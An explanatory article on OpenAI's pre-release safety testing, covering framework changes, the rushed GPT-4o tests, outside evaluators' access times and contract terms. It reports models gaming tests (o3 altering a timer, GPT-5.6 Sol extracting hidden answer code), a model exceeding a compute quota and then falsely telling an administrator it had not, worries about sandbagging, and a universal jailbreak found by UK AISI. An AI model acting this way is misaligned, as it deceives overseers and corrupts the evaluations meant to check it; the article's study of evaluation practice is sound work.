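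A reasonable argument for the new approach is that attackers who can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers, and can't retrain it, can't use the abilities that a fine-tuned copy has. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to reassess an existing model when it starts letting customers fine-tune it, if this makes its earlier reports out of date. But somebody could steal the weights, and testing a fine-tuned copy gives an early idea of what users may achieve later with better prompts and tools. Outsiders can't easily do this testing themselves, since they can fine-tune an unreleased model only if OpenAI lets them.

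OpenAI didn't make this argument openly. In version 2's change log, it wrote that it was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and would consider "a range of techniques," but it didn't mention that it had removed a promise. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes a post on X in which Adler wrote, "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He added that he was "overall happy" to see an update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

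### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post's article was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. All three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

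A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that they took a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed." "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he told the Post. Critics disagreed that a week was enough, but both sides gave the same length, which makes it the firmest figure in either article.

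The representative also said that in the weeks before the one-week testing period, the team had held practice runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. In April, he said, he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests turned up something alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

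The fallback was a sensible precaution, because a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between a dangerous launch and no launch. But it would have helped only if a week was long enough to find the problem. The fallback also suggests that the company treated the launch date as fixed.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" for GPT-4o, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, but she gave no number of days. Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week. That looks like a broken commitment, though the two cases may not be comparable. OpenAI's own team ran the week of tests on GPT-4o, while the testers with the least time for o3 may have been outsiders.

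When the Post published its account, the public had little to check it against. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, almost three months after the launch and about four weeks after the article.

### Later accounts

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had already complained under his own name in a podcast interview of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Adler's later criticism was more about which tests OpenAI ran than how long they took. His *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged delusions and self-harm in 2025. Adler wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests for this behavior and so did not know that the model was going against the company's own goals. Extra weeks of testing would have helped only if someone had used them to build the missing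 test.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These delays were far more expensive than a few more days of testing would have been for o3, but they came during training and were meant to keep models contained. OpenAI did not present them as extra time for outside testers.

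## What the evaluators' own reports show about time and access

Outsiders can't check most of what insiders told the Financial Times about testing times, but evaluators' reports and OpenAI's system cards are easier to verify. For some models, these documents give the number of days an evaluator had, and they often list what the evaluator received along with the model.

### The record by model

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the lengths of access that companies and evaluators have published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so mistakes are possible, but most entries quote the original document. The entries for METR's time with GPT-4.5 and o3 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* and its card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), published on April 16, 2025. METR (2026) listed what it received for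 GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the British institute's test of GPT-5.5, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names two outside testers of that model. Cells are blank where these sources give no detail.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Length of access | Version tested | Information given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About ten weeks before launch | Various snapshots | |
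| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | | |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, jointly | | | |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | Some of OpenAI's own results |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | Earlier checkpoints | Some of OpenAI's own results |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | US AISI and UK AISI | | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | |
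| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of work | Pre-release checkpoint | The model's reasoning; answers to a checklist |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | | Safeguards, but not fully in their final form | |
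| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | The model's reasoning; a setup guide; answers to a questionnaire |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | | | |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to four weeks in under a year, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR didn't report how long it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. So the published figures don't show that evaluators have gained time since the summer of 2025.

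Access has deepened more steadily. For GPT-4.5, METR got an earlier checkpoint and some benchmark numbers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it got the final checkpoint, a second version apparently without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and written answers to questions about risk. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports on later OpenAI models. The newest report it lists is from September 22, 2026, so the list doesn't show whether METR tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

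The length of testing also depends on whose testing is counted. Outside red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, while OpenAI's own team ran its Preparedness tests on the same model in a single week. For GPT-4, miclchen found that OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before launch, but not how long any of them had the model. It is therefore unclear what the six months in the Financial Times article covered.

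Government testers have published fewer figures on time and access. The US and British institutes jointly tested o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and shared their findings with OpenAI before release. The August 2024 agreement was meant to allow this sort of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company "previewed" its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government before launch, and limited the release at the government's request. "Previewed" could mean anything from an hour-long slide presentation to a week of testing.

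### METR's three weeks with o3

OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times article. METR wrote that its evaluation "was conducted in a relatively short time" and that it had used only "simple agent scaffolds," according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation to raise the scores.

OpenAI said METR's work lasted 15 days, while METR said it lasted "only three weeks." They may have counted different things, such as time with the model and time spent on the whole evaluation. If the work continued until the launch on April 16, it started around April 1 by OpenAI's count, or around March 26 by METR's.

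Both figures are at least twice the time METR had for GPT-4.5 two months earlier, and well above the "less than a week" that some testers of o3 described to the Financial Times. METR was probably not among those testers, unless its time was counted from when the final version arrived. OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the launch candidates, but the METR results it reported come from earlier checkpoints.

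METR measures a model's "time horizon," the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long those tasks take people. The time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model METR had tested, and better than METR expected from the past trend.

METR also detected o3 gaming the tests in roughly 1 percent of all attempts, though the rate was much higher on some tasks. In one, the model had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer to record almost no time. METR gave successful cheating a score of zero.

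A model that games a test to score higher might also sandbag, or do worse on purpose. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in what o3 wrote, but thought it might not show up there. METR thought detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning, which more days of testing alone wouldn't have provided.

METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it wrote that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself." Tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances, and METR suggested testing during development, checking for sandbagging, and allowing for the gap between what testers had got a model to do and what it could do. OpenAI had published almost the same passage in the GPT-4.5 system card in February, so METR's doubts about this kind of testing predated o3's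 rushed testing.

Other outside groups tested o3. US AISI examined hacking and biology, and UK AISI examined both of those plus chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model a quota of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and, when a simulated administrator asked about it, replied that it had stayed within the quota. In its summary of this work, OpenAI gives the length of testing only for METR.

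### Why short access usually makes a model look weaker

Suppose a model passes 40 percent of an evaluator's tasks (the numbers here are invented). The evaluator reads through the failures and finds that 70 percent of them come from fixable faults in the setup, such as a tool that cuts off long files or a prompt that makes the model stop too early. Those failures make up 42 percent of all the tasks, so if the model would pass every one of them once the faults were fixed, its true score is 82 percent. An evaluator who ran out of time before reading the failures would have published 40 percent.

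Flawed tests usually underestimate a model's abilities, because a faulty setup rarely makes an incapable model succeed. METR's work on GPT-4.5 shows how this can happen. METR had seven days and ran what the system card calls "quick experiments," using a scaffold tuned for o1. The results were in line with OpenAI's own benchmark numbers, which is somewhat reassuring, though both could have been too low.

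OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much the setup matters. It reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the important parts in view. It also cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with scores still rising at the highest budget.

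Cheating is the exception because it pushes scores up. Catching it takes time, since someone has to check how the model got its answers. According to the playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from gaming the tests. An evaluator without time for that review could have published a figure about twice as high as the corrected one.

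### When more days stop helping

In the invented example, suppose the evaluator fixes half of the remaining faults each week. The score rises from 40 percent to 61 after one week, 71.5 after two, about 77 after three and 79 after four, with each week adding half as much as the week before. However long the evaluator continues, the score won't pass 82 without a better model or a new idea about how to use this one.

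Real faults don't come in such a neat order, and missing a trick that testers would have found in the fifth week could matter a lot. Still, going from one week to three will usually be worth more than going from three to five. The published standards that miclchen collected support a similar length. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under AEF-1, an industry standard, that much time is often necessary for substantially new systems. METR first had access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release on August 7. But it delivered its preliminary results on August 1, and it is unclear whether its access continued until release day. METR's other access windows with published lengths were all much shorter.

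Some tests can't be started in a short window. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before Anthropic launched the model. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken a significant amount of time. UK AISI had three working days with the same model, so OpenAI isn't the only developer whose outside testers have had very little time.

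In other cases the evaluator's tasks limit what it can measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Running the same tasks for another week would have helped little, but spending a few months building tasks that are harder to complete and to cheat on might have helped.

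METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models at software and research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Information from the developer can make up for a failed test, but it also makes the evaluator's conclusion depend partly on the company's own numbers.

When evaluators test safeguards, the timing of their access can matter more than its length. UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a single method that got the model to answer all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external red-teaming campaigns confirmed this, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, though it acknowledged that the fix may well have worked.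 Even one more day of testing could have been valuable if it came after the fix.

### What OpenAI gives evaluators, and on what terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes the access the company gives outside testers. By default, OpenAI gives them models it intends to release. It provides deeper access, such as a version trained to answer even harmful requests, when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. For GPT-5, groups running hacking and biology tests used the model with and without safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning.

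METR was able to read GPT-5's reasoning, a need it had identified when testing o3. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that METR used AI to review the reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist," which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Access to the reasoning is probably the biggest improvement in the record, because it let METR look for deliberate underperformance, which it could not have ruled out by testing o3 for longer.

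OpenAI also has outsiders review its methods rather than run their own tests. Before it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing this work, and OpenAI changed the final training process in response. OpenAI argued that few organizations outside the big AI companies could have run such an experiment. It had stopped promising this kind of fine-tuning test for its models in general.

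OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the results. Some decline, including METR, which accepts free access and computing credits but no money for evaluations.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Results from versions that the public can't use count as confidential, including results from snapshots of a model. Starting on an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but they may then need OpenAI's permission to discuss their results from it even after OpenAI releases the finished model.

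METR reported that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was for confidential material, not conclusions about safety, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight," though it also called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

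OpenAI's May 2026 playbook focuses on how to test well. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This should save evaluators some of the early days they would otherwise spend repairing a scaffold. The playbook also has a long list of details that evaluators should publish, including the scaffold, the number of attempts, the running time and the cost, but not the number of days they had the model.

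### METR's exercise with four companies

METR announced in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that it planned to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. It ran a first trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the trial's terms.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four. Because the exercise wasn't tied to a product launch, no release date limited METR's time, and it could examine models that the public might not see for months. METR's *Progress Report*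 (2026) called this approach much more promising for assessing the risks of misaligned AI than testing a single model when it goes on sale.

The companies could not veto the public report, a change from the arrangement for individual models. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies decided which of their own non-public information METR could publish. METR promised to flag removals only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment.

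METR acknowledged how much it depends on the companies' goodwill. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

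Any company could also withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships, and it may have helped persuade four competitors to take part. Withdrawals weren't announced, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR lists another exercise for August to October 2026.
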